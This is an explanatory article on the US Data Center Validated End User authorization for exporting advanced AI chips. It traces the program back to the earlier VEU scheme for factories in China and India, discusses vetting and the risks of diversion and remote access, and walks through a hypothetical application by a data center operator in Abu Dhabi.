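# The Data Center Validated End User Authorization for AI Chip Exports

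## What the authorization did and the export controls behind it

The Data Center Validated End User authorization, or Data Center VEU, is an export permission that the United States introduced on 2 October 2024. A data center operator abroad that passed one US government review could then receive advanced AI chips without a separate export license for each purchase. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls on commercial goods and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It applied to countries where AI chips need a license, except those under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to Reuters' *US sets new rule that could spur AI chips to the Middle East* (2024), a US official expected applicants to come mostly from places such as the Middle East.

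### Why an AI chip needs a license

An export license is a government's written permission for a particular transaction. BIS's rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers shipments out of the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Most commercial goods need no license for most destinations. Whether a license is required depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. An exporter starts by looking up the item on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a number and a set of countries for which BIS requires a license.

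In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave AI chips their own export control entries through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Entry 3A090 covered high-performance chips, 4A090 covered computers and components that contain them, and sending either to China required a license. BIS argued that the Chinese government was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. Officials were to review most applications under a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse a license unless the applicant gives a strong reason to grant it.

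A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found two gaps in the 2022 controls. First, some chips just outside the limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. Nvidia, for example, had designed the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower connections to other chips, to stay within the rules. Second, the controls stopped at China's border, so they did little to prevent Chinese companies from buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers with them outside China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) cited public reports of both practices.

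From 17 November 2023, BIS required a license for shipments to a much longer list of countries. The EAR sorts countries into lettered groups, and the new list covered three: D:1, countries that raise national security concerns; D:4, countries of concern for missile technology; and D:5, countries under a US arms embargo, including China. (Rules about D:5 usually name Macau too.) Countries that also belong to the friendlier groups A:5 or A:6 were exempt, so shipments to Israel, a D:4 country, needed no license. BIS also required a license for shipments elsewhere if the recipient company or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

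The export controls covered Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Kuwait because they were in Country Group D:4. The US government had created that group with missiles in mind, and now used it to decide who could freely buy AI servers. In a September 2024 Reuters report, *US sets new rule that could spur AI chip shipments to the Middle East*, Freifeld described the affected area as parts of the Middle East and Central Asia.

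BIS kept the presumption of denial for Macau and the D:5 countries, including China. For the other newly covered countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, its stated policy was a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. As of 19 November 2026, BIS requires licenses for the same three groups and now also for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

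### Which chips the controls cover

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The 2023 rule defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

and adds up the result over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. One such step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and since the industry counts that as two operations, the formula has a 2 in front. The bit length is the size of the numbers that go into the multiplication. Including it puts chips that work with short numbers very fast on the same scale as chips that work with longer numbers more slowly.

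Nvidia's A100, the company's leading data center chip when it came out in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992. Nvidia's data sheet lists a peak of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already includes the factor of two (the chip performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second), so the TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. On 8-bit numbers, the chip performs 624 trillion operations per second, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. When the results for different bit lengths differ, BIS uses the highest. It ignores the doubled figures that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

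The main threshold is 4,800, so the A100 is over it by 4 percent. Its successor, the H100, has a TPP of roughly 15,800.

Buyers could get around a limit on each chip by buying more, smaller chips. BIS therefore added a second measure in 2023, "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimeters. A data center chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the top category if its performance density is 5.92 or more.

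Some products, such as encryption devices, already had another number on the control list before BIS wrote the AI entries. If such a product also reaches the AI thresholds, BIS marks it with the suffix ".z" and controls it in the same way. The Data Center VEU existed mainly for controlled AI chips, meaning chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090 and the related .z items. An approved site could also receive many other listed items that a data center needs.

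### A license for each deal, or one approval for the site

Suppose a company in Abu Dhabi wants to fill a hall with H100 servers. Under ordinary licensing, its supplier files an application that describes the goods, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. BIS consults other departments and may attach conditions. If BIS approves, the license covers the transaction described in the application. Buying more servers than that, or buying from a different supplier, requires a new application.

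A validated end user holds a standing authorization. The government examines the recipient in advance, and BIS publishes the company's name and approved addresses in the EAR. Exporters may then send eligible goods to those addresses without applying for a license. BIS set out the terms in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). The company could move chips within the country only between its own approved locations, and it needed separate permission to send them to another country. BIS could revise, suspend or revoke the status.

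Applying for the authorization was voluntary. A company that was refused faced no new license requirement and could still buy chips under ordinary licenses. At least formally, refusal left it where it had started, except that it had spent effort on the application and disclosed information about its business.

BIS had used validated end-user authorizations since 2007 for companies in China and, later, India. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* noted that the data center version had more barriers to entry than the older program. Stricter entry requirements would be expected, since the government was giving up the chance to review each deal before the chips leave, as it does under licensing. Under a standing authorization, officials examine a company much more closely once, then rely on its reports and on inspections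 to learn whether anything has changed.

### Diversion and remote access

The vetting had to deal with two risks, and they call for different checks.

Diversion means physically moving a chip to a place or user that its authorization does not cover. A trading company might order servers for a data center in Dubai, take delivery, and fly them to Shenzhen. An inspector who later counted the machines at the data center would find them missing.

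Remote access means using a chip's computing power over a network while the chip stays where it is. A Chinese AI developer might rent a thousand chips in that same Dubai data center and train a model on them from an office in Beijing. The inspector would still find every server in its rack. To detect this arrangement, the inspector would need to know who the customers are, who owns them, and how much computing power each one uses.

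American officials worried that chips sent to the Gulf would be resold to China or used remotely by Chinese organizations. *Commerce Considering Country-Specific Chip Export Caps*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reported growing concern among policymakers that some chips bound for the Middle East were ultimately going to China. *U.S. delays Nvidia, AMD AI GPU export licenses to Middle East*, from the technology site Tom's Hardware, cited both resale to China and the possibility that Chinese organizations would train language models on the chips through the cloud. Fears about what might happen are weaker evidence than a seized shipment or a named customer would be. But the 2023 rule had already cited reports of Chinese companies operating data centers abroad, so the worry about remote use had some basis.

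Export law was designed for goods that cross borders, so it fits remote access awkwardly. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked cloud companies for ideas on further rules, including a duty to identify their customers. In 2024, it planned to address remote access through conditions on each site approved under the Data Center VEU. These could include on-site reviews by US officials and a cap on the computing power that a site could provide to countries or organizations of concern. BIS did not impose a worldwide license requirement on chips for data centers that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies until November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes such arrangements in third countries as a way around the agency's limits on physical shipments.

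### What BIS wanted in 2024, and what companies wanted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the program on 30 September 2024 in *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024). BIS said the program would hold data centers with advanced AI systems to high standards of physical security and cybersecurity. It would also reduce the burden on industry, because a data center would meet the government's requirements once, at the start, and its suppliers could then ship under a single general authorization. In the rule itself, BIS wrote of "quick and reliable" exports to users it had already approved. It also argued that chips in well-guarded sites could benefit health care and education, even in countries where it still wanted to require licenses.

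The phrase "quick and reliable" was a response to a complaint about licensing delays. In May 2024 Bloomberg's *US Is Slowing AI Chip Exports to Middle East by Nvidia, AMD* reported that officials had for several weeks delayed or not answered license applications for large shipments to the Middle East. One of its sources mentioned customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. It was unclear how many chips made a shipment "large" or how long the delay would last. Microsoft was planning to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the prospect of export licenses was a major part of those negotiations.

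According to Bloomberg, officials were deliberately holding back the applications, so slow paperwork did not fully explain the delay. They were carrying out a national security review and working out a strategy for advanced chips abroad, including who should manage and guard the data centers. The presumption of approval did not help an applicant while officials refused to decide the case. A standing authorization could spare a company from waiting again with every order, but the government still had to decide whom to trust, and it would now do so when vetting the site.

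The idea predated the slowdown that Bloomberg described. Thea Kendler, then the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export administration, had said in April 2024 that BIS was looking to expand the validated end user program, as Export Compliance Daily recalled. The agency seems to have had a small number of large operators in mind, since it based its paperwork estimate on ten applications resulting from the rule. Complaints about licensing continued after the program's first months. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) described licensing bottlenecks and staff losses at BIS while the agency was still vetting Nvidia's exports to the Middle East.

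### Timeline

- 2007: BIS starts the original Validated End User program, which comes to cover companies in China and India.
- October 2024: BIS opens the program to data centers. The rule takes effect on 2 October.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, which replaces the Data Center VEU with two new types, the Universal VEU and the National VEU.
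- May 2025: Under the Trump administration, BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- July 2026: BIS issues a rule on AI chip exports to the United Arab Emirates.
- November 2026: BIS formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and adds its control on remote access. Both changes take effect on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster reported the same day.

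## The earlier program for factories in China and India

The original validated end user program had run for seventeen years when BIS added the data center version in 2024 and renamed the older one General VEU. It is the longest-running test of approving a site in advance and checking on it afterwards. The evidence is limited because few companies took part and the governments kept many of the terms secret.

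### The first approvals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the program in June 2007. Its rule, *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), states a policy of helping American exporters sell to civilian customers in China without strengthening the Chinese military. The rule also tightened controls on sales to military customers by requiring a license for 31 items that had previously needed none.

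*Export Controls* (2008), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how companies were vetted. An applicant listed the goods it wanted and the sites that would receive them, and it agreed to visits by US officials. The Commerce Department checked the company's ownership, its history under export licenses, and anything the intelligence agencies knew about it. The End-User Review Committee, a panel from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, then had to approve the company unanimously. The committee approved the first five companies without visiting them, because its members already knew the companies from years of license applications.

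Commerce announced those five in October 2007. Applied Materials China, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) and Shanghai Hua Hong NEC Electronics could receive chipmaking equipment or materials. The other two were National Semiconductor and BHA Aerocomposite Parts, whose approval included carbon fiber and machine tools. The five imported about $54.3 million of American goods under license in 2006, roughly 18 percent of all licensed exports to China, according to FreightWaves' *Commerce approves first 5 Chinese firms for VEU status*. Commerce expected a second group of five to raise that share to 40 percent.

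Approvals had no expiry date and excluded anything that the United States controls for missile technology or crime control reasons. Commerce also sent each company a confidential letter with further terms, which could, for example, restrict the kinds of chips the company made with its imported tools. China Business Review's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China* pointed out that exporters bore some of the legal risk if a shipment broke these terms but never saw the letters.

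The list grew slowly and still had five names in December 2008. BIS added a company in China in April 2009 and the first one in India that July. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition to the List of Validated End-Users* (2010) added another company in China in January 2010.

### The military links of two approved companies

In January 2008, three months after the first approvals, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a nongovernmental research group, published *In China We Trust?*, which argued that two of the five companies should never have been approved. It traced the ownership of one of them, Hua Hong NEC, through a chain of companies to China Electronics Corporation, a state conglomerate that makes military electronics as well as consumer goods. The US Justice Department had described one of the conglomerate's subsidiaries as a "technology procurement arm of the People's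 Liberation Army". The State Department had penalized another in December 2006 under a law against weapons proliferation to Iran and Syria.

BHA's owners included AVIC I, a state company that built China's fighters and bombers. AVIC I's trading arm was under US sanctions at the time. BHA's American owners, Boeing and Hexcel, had both paid fines over exports to China.

The Wisconsin Project also described how a diversion might work. A validated company could order more of a controlled item than it needed for production and pass the surplus to a sister company that supplied the army. American officials would learn of the order only from the exporter's annual report, perhaps long after the goods were in use, and the company might face no penalty worse than losing its validated status. The group wanted Commerce to suspend the program until it had a review process that considered an applicant's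 affiliates.

This argument about risk was based on ownership and the conduct of related companies. It did not depend on any diversion of goods, and little had been shipped under the program by then. Still, the criticism exposed a weakness in vetting one site at a time, because a factory with a clean record can belong to a group without one.

Export Law Blog reported that Representative Edward Markey wrote to Commerce to ask whether the program had unwisely loosened controls. Commerce gave its fullest public defense in December 2008, when the Washington Times reported that the program might end. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Statement of Under Secretary of Commerce Mario Mancuso* (2008), Mancuso replied that validated companies went through a much more demanding review than a license required, and that all five had a proven record of commercial use. His reply addressed the companies'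 own behavior, but the Wisconsin Project had complained about their parents and sister companies.

Three months earlier, in its comments on the GAO review, Commerce had objected to the phrase "Chinese companies" because two of the five were subsidiaries of American firms, one was listed on stock exchanges in New York and Hong Kong, and two were joint ventures "with partial Chinese ownership". By elimination, the joint ventures were Hua Hong NEC and BHA. Commerce also asked GAO to stop calling validated companies "trusted", since approval was based on screening. GAO answered that Commerce officials had used the word themselves, including in testimony to Congress that April.

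### The 2008 review and access to Chinese factories

GAO began its work in October 2007 at the request of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. Its staff analyzed licensing data, interviewed officials in Washington and Beijing, and visited the three companies that could receive chipmaking equipment.

Hardly anyone was using the authorization. By June 2008, only one of the three companies had received anything under it. About 6 percent of American chipmaking equipment exported to China since the first approvals had gone through the program, and the rest had gone under licenses. In three cases, exporters had obtained licenses for goods they could have shipped without one. The reasons companies gave included an industry slump and unfinished changes to their administrative systems.

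Inspection was the more serious problem. Commerce planned to review each company's records and reports every six months, and to send officials to a site if the reviews gave it reason to. It told GAO that its long-term support for the program would depend on whether it could make meaningful visits. But in October 2007, the month of the first approvals, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) forbade companies to host foreign officials for export-control investigations without its permission. MOFCOM also asked the United States to approve no more companies until the two governments had agreed on terms.

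To make inspections possible, Commerce relied on a secret 2004 understanding with China about checks on licensed goods. Under it, the buyer needed a statement from the Chinese government about the shipment. The VEU rules did not require one, so in April 2008 Commerce asked the five companies to obtain the statements voluntarily. This removed some of the convenience that was supposed to attract companies to the program, and some suppliers kept using their existing licenses because the statement took too much time and paperwork.

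Commerce also had no settled procedure for visits. As of September 2008, other departments had not yet agreed to its draft criteria for choosing sites, and its export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she knew of no instructions for conducting a review. GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the program in China until it had an inspection agreement and written procedures.

Commerce replied that a new agreement would make the program more convenient but that security did not depend on one. It said that the 2004 understanding already allowed inspections, that it had general procedures for checking exported goods, and that officials had to tailor each visit to the company. GAO agreed that visits needed tailoring but maintained that the existing procedures were meant only to confirm that a particular item was being used as its license stated, whereas a VEU review was supposed to examine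 the company's compliance as a whole.

Ordinary licensing had a similar problem. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licenses for chipmaking equipment and materials for China, and 903 of them called for a check after delivery. China restricted those checks too, and Commerce would not let GAO publish how many it had made. But licensed shipments had at least been reviewed before they left, so a government that kept inspectors out weakened the VEU program more than it weakened licensing.

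The program nearly ended. According to China Business Review, BIS stopped taking applications in mid-2008 and disbanded the office that coordinated the committee's work. In January 2009, the United States and China signed an agreement in Beijing. WTTL's *VEU Deal with Chinese Could Clear Five More Applications* (2009) reported that American officials could now audit compliance records and interview employees, whereas the older arrangement had allowed only physical checks. Five applications had been waiting for more than a year. BIS's *BIS Announces Full Implementation of the Validated End-User Program for China* (2009) described the agreement as a milestone.

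It is unclear how many inspections followed. Mancuso had already said in December 2008 that Commerce had recently carried out checks under the older framework. GAO later marked both its recommendations as implemented, recording that Commerce officials said they had begun site reviews after the agreement. But a China Business Review article written after July 2009 reported every indication that no on-site audit had yet taken place. It added that MOFCOM had to arrange any audit and would supervise it. Those terms ruled out surprise visits. The text of the agreement also remained secret, so nobody outside the two governments could judge what an inspector was entitled to see.

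### The Korean chipmakers and the 2023 expansion

The program became far more important after October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools to advanced factories in China. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix of South Korea, two of the largest memory chip makers, had large plants there. The US government first gave them temporary relief from the restrictions, then turned to the VEU program in October 2023 for a lasting solution.

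The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the list of goods that Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese subsidiaries could receive. Baker McKenzie's *BIS issues new rule expanding items eligible for VEU program* explained that the new list included items that the advanced computing and semiconductor rules now controlled. A correction followed that November. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security amended Export Administration Regulations*, the companies could receive everything subject to the EAR except extreme ultraviolet equipment, which prints the finest circuits, and certain related goods.

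In 2009, BIS presented the program as a simpler way to receive goods that a company could already get under individual licenses. The 2023 approvals went further by shielding two foreign manufacturers from most of the new restrictions on chip production in China, with hardly any limit on the type of equipment they could receive.

Two other foreign-owned plants had validated status. One was a memory factory in Dalian that SK hynix had agreed to buy from Intel in 2020, and its approval covered a narrower range of goods. The other was the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's plant in Nanjing. The US government never publicized that approval, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. Any count of participants based on the published list is therefore too low.

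### Removals in 2024 and 2025

BIS began to cut the program back in December 2024. It removed companies in the same rule that added others to the Entity List, its register of organizations that face special license requirements. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), published alongside that rule, BIS justified the package by arguing that China wanted a chip industry that did not depend on foreign suppliers and would use it to modernize its military. The removals came under the Biden administration, which had broadened the Korean approvals a year earlier.

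On 29 August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would also remove Samsung's and SK hynix's subsidiaries and the Dalian plant from the program on 31 December. TSMC said that its Nanjing site would lose its status the same day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called the program a "Biden-era loophole", which fits the 2023 expansion but not the program itself, which dated from 2007. The main reason BIS gave was that the exemption put US companies at an unfair disadvantage, since no American-owned chip factory in China had it. BIS intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not capacity expansions or technology upgrades.

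The announcement did not accuse any of the companies of diverting equipment or breaking the terms of their approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), the rule that carried out the decision, gives no reasons beyond the committee's determination. The removals are therefore poor evidence that vetting had failed to protect the equipment. They show that a company can comply with the terms of its approval and still lose its status when the US government changes its policy on what it wants built abroad.

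BIS expected 1,000 additional license applications a year as a result. It estimated that filling in the forms would take 495 hours in total, or just under half an hour for each application. The companies and their suppliers were more worried about the wait for an answer, and ArentFox Schiff doubted that licenses would arrive in time to prevent disruption, given the delays at BIS. *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout* (Jie, 2025) reported similar concern in Seoul about interrupted production. China's MOFCOM also objected, accusing the United States of acting selfishly and turning export controls into a tool.

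### Annual licenses

The interruption expected on 31 December did not happen. On 30 December, The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Washington had granted Samsung and SK Hynix licenses for all of 2026. TSMC also received a license, which the company said allowed its Nanjing plant to receive controlled items "without the need for individual vendor licenses", as quoted in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025).

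An annual license of this kind keeps the most useful feature of validated status: one decision covers many suppliers. But the license expires after a year and limits quantities, as AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reported. The government can therefore decide each year how much equipment a plant may receive. Under the open-ended approvals of 2023, it would have had to revoke the status or renegotiate its terms to set such a limit.

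The Dalian plant shows how that control gives the Commerce Department leverage in negotiations. SK hynix wanted more American equipment to fill empty clean-room space there. It argued that memory chips from an expanded Dalian plant would help pay for two factories in New York State, where its subsidiary Solidigm planned to invest about $45 billion, and that it would fall behind competitors without more advanced production in China. Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, kept to the 2025 policy of not allowing American tools for expansion or upgrades. The two sides were still negotiating a separate license to maintain the plant in 2027.

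Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that by 6 December 2026, Washington had not granted the licenses for expansion and Solidigm had dropped the New York plants. But the policy did not stop all investment in China. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that Samsung and SK Hynix were upgrading existing lines at their Chinese plants for NAND, a type of storage memory, and raising equipment spending there through 2027.

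### From factory tools to AI chips

For data centers, the most direct lesson from the China program is to negotiate inspection access before approving companies. Commerce did the reverse, which gave MOFCOM fifteen months when it could hold up inspections. Under the 2024 rule, as published in the Federal Register, vetting included assurances from the host government, so an applicant's government had to deal with Washington before approval. But an American inspector in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh is also on another government's territory, and a general promise of safe use is weaker than an agreed right to enter and count servers.

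The Wisconsin Project's point about affiliates applies almost unchanged to data centers. An operator may have careful staff and good physical security while its owner, or another company in the same group, does business with the Chinese military. The quantity problem also remains, because a company with an open-ended approval can order more chips than it needs, leaving officials to detect the surplus later.

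Even a perfect record of keeping lithography machines in place would be weak evidence that the same methods can prevent the physical diversion of thousands of AI processor boards. A machine that etches or prints circuits is a large piece of equipment in a clean room, and it usually needs parts and service from its manufacturer. A company that moved one secretly would have to dismantle it, ship it and keep it working without the maker's open help. An AI processor board, by contrast, fits in a suitcase and will run in any compatible server. The 2007 approvals did include more portable goods, such as carbon fiber and pressure gauges, which would make a closer comparison, but companies shipped too little under the program in its early years to test how well it controlled them.

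Factories have only a partial counterpart to remote access. A chip plant can serve a forbidden customer without moving its tools, by making chips for that customer. GAO described one safeguard, in which a validated company could keep a system that traced orders so that officials could check its customer list during a visit. Chips take about two months to make and must then be physically delivered, whereas a data center can rent out its processors within minutes and deliver the results over a network. The evidence of who used the processors is in account records and usage logs, which the operator itself keeps.

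## How a data center applied and was vetted

BIS sent data center applications to the same committee that had approved the factories in China and India, but asked data centers for far more information. A data center had to describe its owners, customers, network, security and suppliers, and its host country's government had to give assurances to the US government. The procedure stayed the same until January 2025, when BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set stricter standards.

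A hypothetical applicant, Khor Cloud, illustrates the procedure. The company is in Abu Dhabi, rents out computing power, and wants 5,000 H100 accelerators, the processors that do most of the computing in an AI data center. It would put 3,500 in its own building in Abu Dhabi and 1,500 in a hall it leases in Fujairah, another emirate. One of its customers is a software firm in Dubai. A company in Shenzhen owns 30 percent of that firm, and an Emirati family company owns the rest.

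### Which sites and goods qualified

A site qualified if BIS required a license to send controlled AI chips to its country and the country was not in Group D:5. Khor Cloud meets both conditions. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* (2024), a law firm's guide to the rule, listed the United Arab Emirates among its examples of eligible countries, along with Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Oman, Egypt, Pakistan and Vietnam. Sites in Iraq, Lebanon and Syria were ineligible because those countries were among the 23 in D:5 at the time. A data center in France or Brazil did not need the authorization in 2024 because suppliers could generally ship chips there without a license.

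This test depended only on the site's location, so a Chinese company's data center in Abu Dhabi would have passed, and the committee would have had to deal with its ownership later. The clause on destinations does not mention Macau, although BIS usually treats Macau like a D:5 country.

BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the regulation that set the terms, let an approved site receive anything on the Commerce Control List that needed a license for the site's country and was "necessary for a data center". This could include software and technical know-how as well as hardware. As in the factory program, BIS excluded missile-technology and crime-control items. It also excluded the "600 series", which consists mainly of military goods. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, these have a 6 in the third position of their control number, as in 3A611.

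An official could apply the exclusions by looking up the item, but had to judge what was "necessary" because BIS did not define the word. Servers for paying customers clearly count, but several hundred spare accelerators in a storeroom are a harder case.

Another problem is that the leased hall in Fujairah may not qualify. Under the older program, a company could use its goods at its own facility or at one over which it "demonstrates effective control". For data centers, BIS wrote only "the end user's own facility". On a strict reading, Khor Cloud could not put any chips in Fujairah. On a looser reading, a long lease on a locked hall would be enough. The choice also affects security, because the landlord's staff may control the doors and cameras in a shared building.

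Khor Cloud could apply for itself, or a supplier could apply on its behalf. Either would send BIS an advisory opinion request, a letter companies normally use to ask how the export rules apply to them. A supplier would need Khor Cloud's customer list and security plans to complete the application, and Khor Cloud might not want to share them. The US government could also nominate a candidate, which could decline.

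### Ownership and links to listed organizations

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* sets out the contents of the application. One part applied to every candidate for validated status, and a second applied only to data centers.

Khor Cloud has to give every name it does business under and the street address of each of its locations in the country. It must also describe its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any business it does with governments or armed forces. From this, a reviewer could find a parent or sister company that works for the Chinese military, which the Wisconsin Project had accused Commerce of overlooking in 2007. But BIS set no limit on how much of an applicant a Chinese investor could own, and it did not say which military business was acceptable. Large companies in the Gulf often have state investors, so a reviewer could learn little from a tie to the local government.

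Khor Cloud must also describe any dealings with organizations on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, a similar register of military buyers. In the preamble to the rule, published in the Federal Register, BIS also asked about links to organizations under Treasury Department sanctions and about State Department penalties for weapons proliferation. The Supplement, which is the binding text, does not include either request.

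A reviewer can check a name against a list in minutes, so this part of the application is close to an objective test. But applicants only had to give an "overview" of the relationship, and BIS did not say that a link to a listed organization would disqualify them.

### The customer with a Chinese shareholder

Applicants had to list their current and potential customers unless a law or some other exceptional circumstance prevented it. Khor Cloud therefore names the Dubai software firm. It does not have to say who owns the firm, because the Supplement required ownership information only about the applicant. To find the Shenzhen shareholder, a reviewer would have to research the firm or use BIS's power to request more information.

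If the reviewer discovers the shareholder, the closest thing to a test is BIS's November 2023 license requirement. As Holland & Knight (2026) describe it, the requirement would cover the Dubai firm only if its headquarters or ultimate parent were in Macau or a D:5 country, but its head office and majority owner are both in the Emirates. If the Shenzhen company raised its stake to 60 percent, the firm would probably have a Chinese ultimate parent. Khor Cloud would then have to tell BIS promptly if the change was material to its application, even while the committee was still considering the application.

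Even then, the test would not settle the matter, because BIS wrote it for companies that receive chips and the Dubai firm would only rent time on them. BIS said in a January 2009 opinion, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from giving such access to customers in restricted countries. BIS has since made claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements with Chinese customers, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

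The committee therefore had to use its discretion to reject Khor Cloud, accept its Dubai customer, or approve Khor Cloud on condition that the customer received only limited computing power. BIS had named such a cap as a possible condition, but it did not say what the "prohibited thresholds" were or which entities and countries were "of concern".

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a supplier to get a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total (about 760 H100s) to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The Dubai firm would not count toward that total, however large its contract, because its ultimate parent is Emirati, whereas a committee with discretion could at least have asked about the other 30 percent.

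Even if the Shenzhen company were on the Entity List, little would change. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that extended the restrictions on certain listed organizations to affiliates they own by 50 percent or more, so a 30 percent stake would fall below the threshold. BIS also suspended that rule two months later in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

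### Computing power for each use

Applicants had to submit a "technology control plan" that described how much computing power each use required. A reviewer could compare the plan with the size of the order. Khor Cloud's 5,000 accelerators have a combined TPP of about 79 million. If its plan assigns 2,000 of them to an Arabic language model, 1,500 to banks and hospitals, and 1,000 to startups, then 500 accelerators, or about 8 million TPP, have no stated use. They may be spares or room for growth, but someone could also intend to resell them, so the reviewer would have a specific reason to ask.

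The check is only as reliable as the applicant's forecast, and a new cloud company may not know who its customers will be in a year. Under the Supplement, applicants had to describe the controlled items, give their control numbers and technical specifications, and explain why the data center needed them, but they did not have to state the number of chips directly. A reviewer would have to work out the quantity from the computing power figures or ask Khor Cloud for it.

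### Security, tenants and Chinese equipment

Much of the rest of the file covered how the data center would operate. The Supplement does not explain each item's purpose, but most correspond to a recognizable weakness.

| What Khor Cloud submits | What a reviewer could detect |
|---|---|
| Physical security at each address | A loading area or server hall from which someone could remove boards unseen |
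| Rules for employees' access, and a personnel security plan | Administrators whom nobody has screened, or staff who can enter areas they do not need |
| Network design and service providers | An outside contractor that can reach the servers remotely |
| The standard cloud settings for tenants, and how the company manages their identities and access | Accounts that Khor Cloud cannot trace to a known customer |
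| A logging and monitoring plan | Gaps in the records that would later show who used the chips |
| A plan for identifying, investigating and reporting incidents | No one with responsibility for a missing server or a misused account |
| Recordkeeping, export control training and compliance procedures | Staff who could not match a delivery to the authorization that covers it |

"Tenants" are customers who share a cloud company's machines. How the company identifies them was probably the most useful question about remote access, since a customer list is of little use if one customer can pass its login to another. But the Supplement does not prescribe how to verify a customer, how long to keep logs, or how many guards or cameras a site needs. It also calls only for a "cybersecurity plan". In the preamble, BIS wrote that this plan should cover compliance with "relevant" standards from the National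 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, but did not name the standards.

The Supplement was much more definite about Chinese suppliers. Khor Cloud must describe a plan to keep Chinese-origin equipment out of the data center and Chinese vendors out of its supply chain. A reviewer could use the plan to find, for example, a Chinese-made network switch that might give outsiders a way in. Taken literally, though, the requirement would also cover American-brand power supplies, cables and fans made in China, and few data centers could meet it. The preamble refers instead to "prohibited technology" and "prohibited vendors", which would be a much narrower restriction, so an applicant could not tell how strictly the committee would read the Supplement.

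Finally, someone with authority to bind Khor Cloud signs a statement on its letterhead. The company acknowledges that it must not divert the goods, promises to follow the rules on use and recordkeeping, and agrees to let US officials review its sites. If Khor Cloud later turns inspectors away, the government can cite a clear breach of this statement.

### The host government's assurance

Khor Cloud needs its national government's help with the next step. BIS wrote in the preamble that reviewers would consider whether the host country had given the United States assurances about "the safe and secure use of the technology". An interested company's national government would have to contact the Commerce and State departments to provide them. Export Compliance Daily reported that the host country would "need" to give the assurances, and King & Spalding also described them as mandatory.

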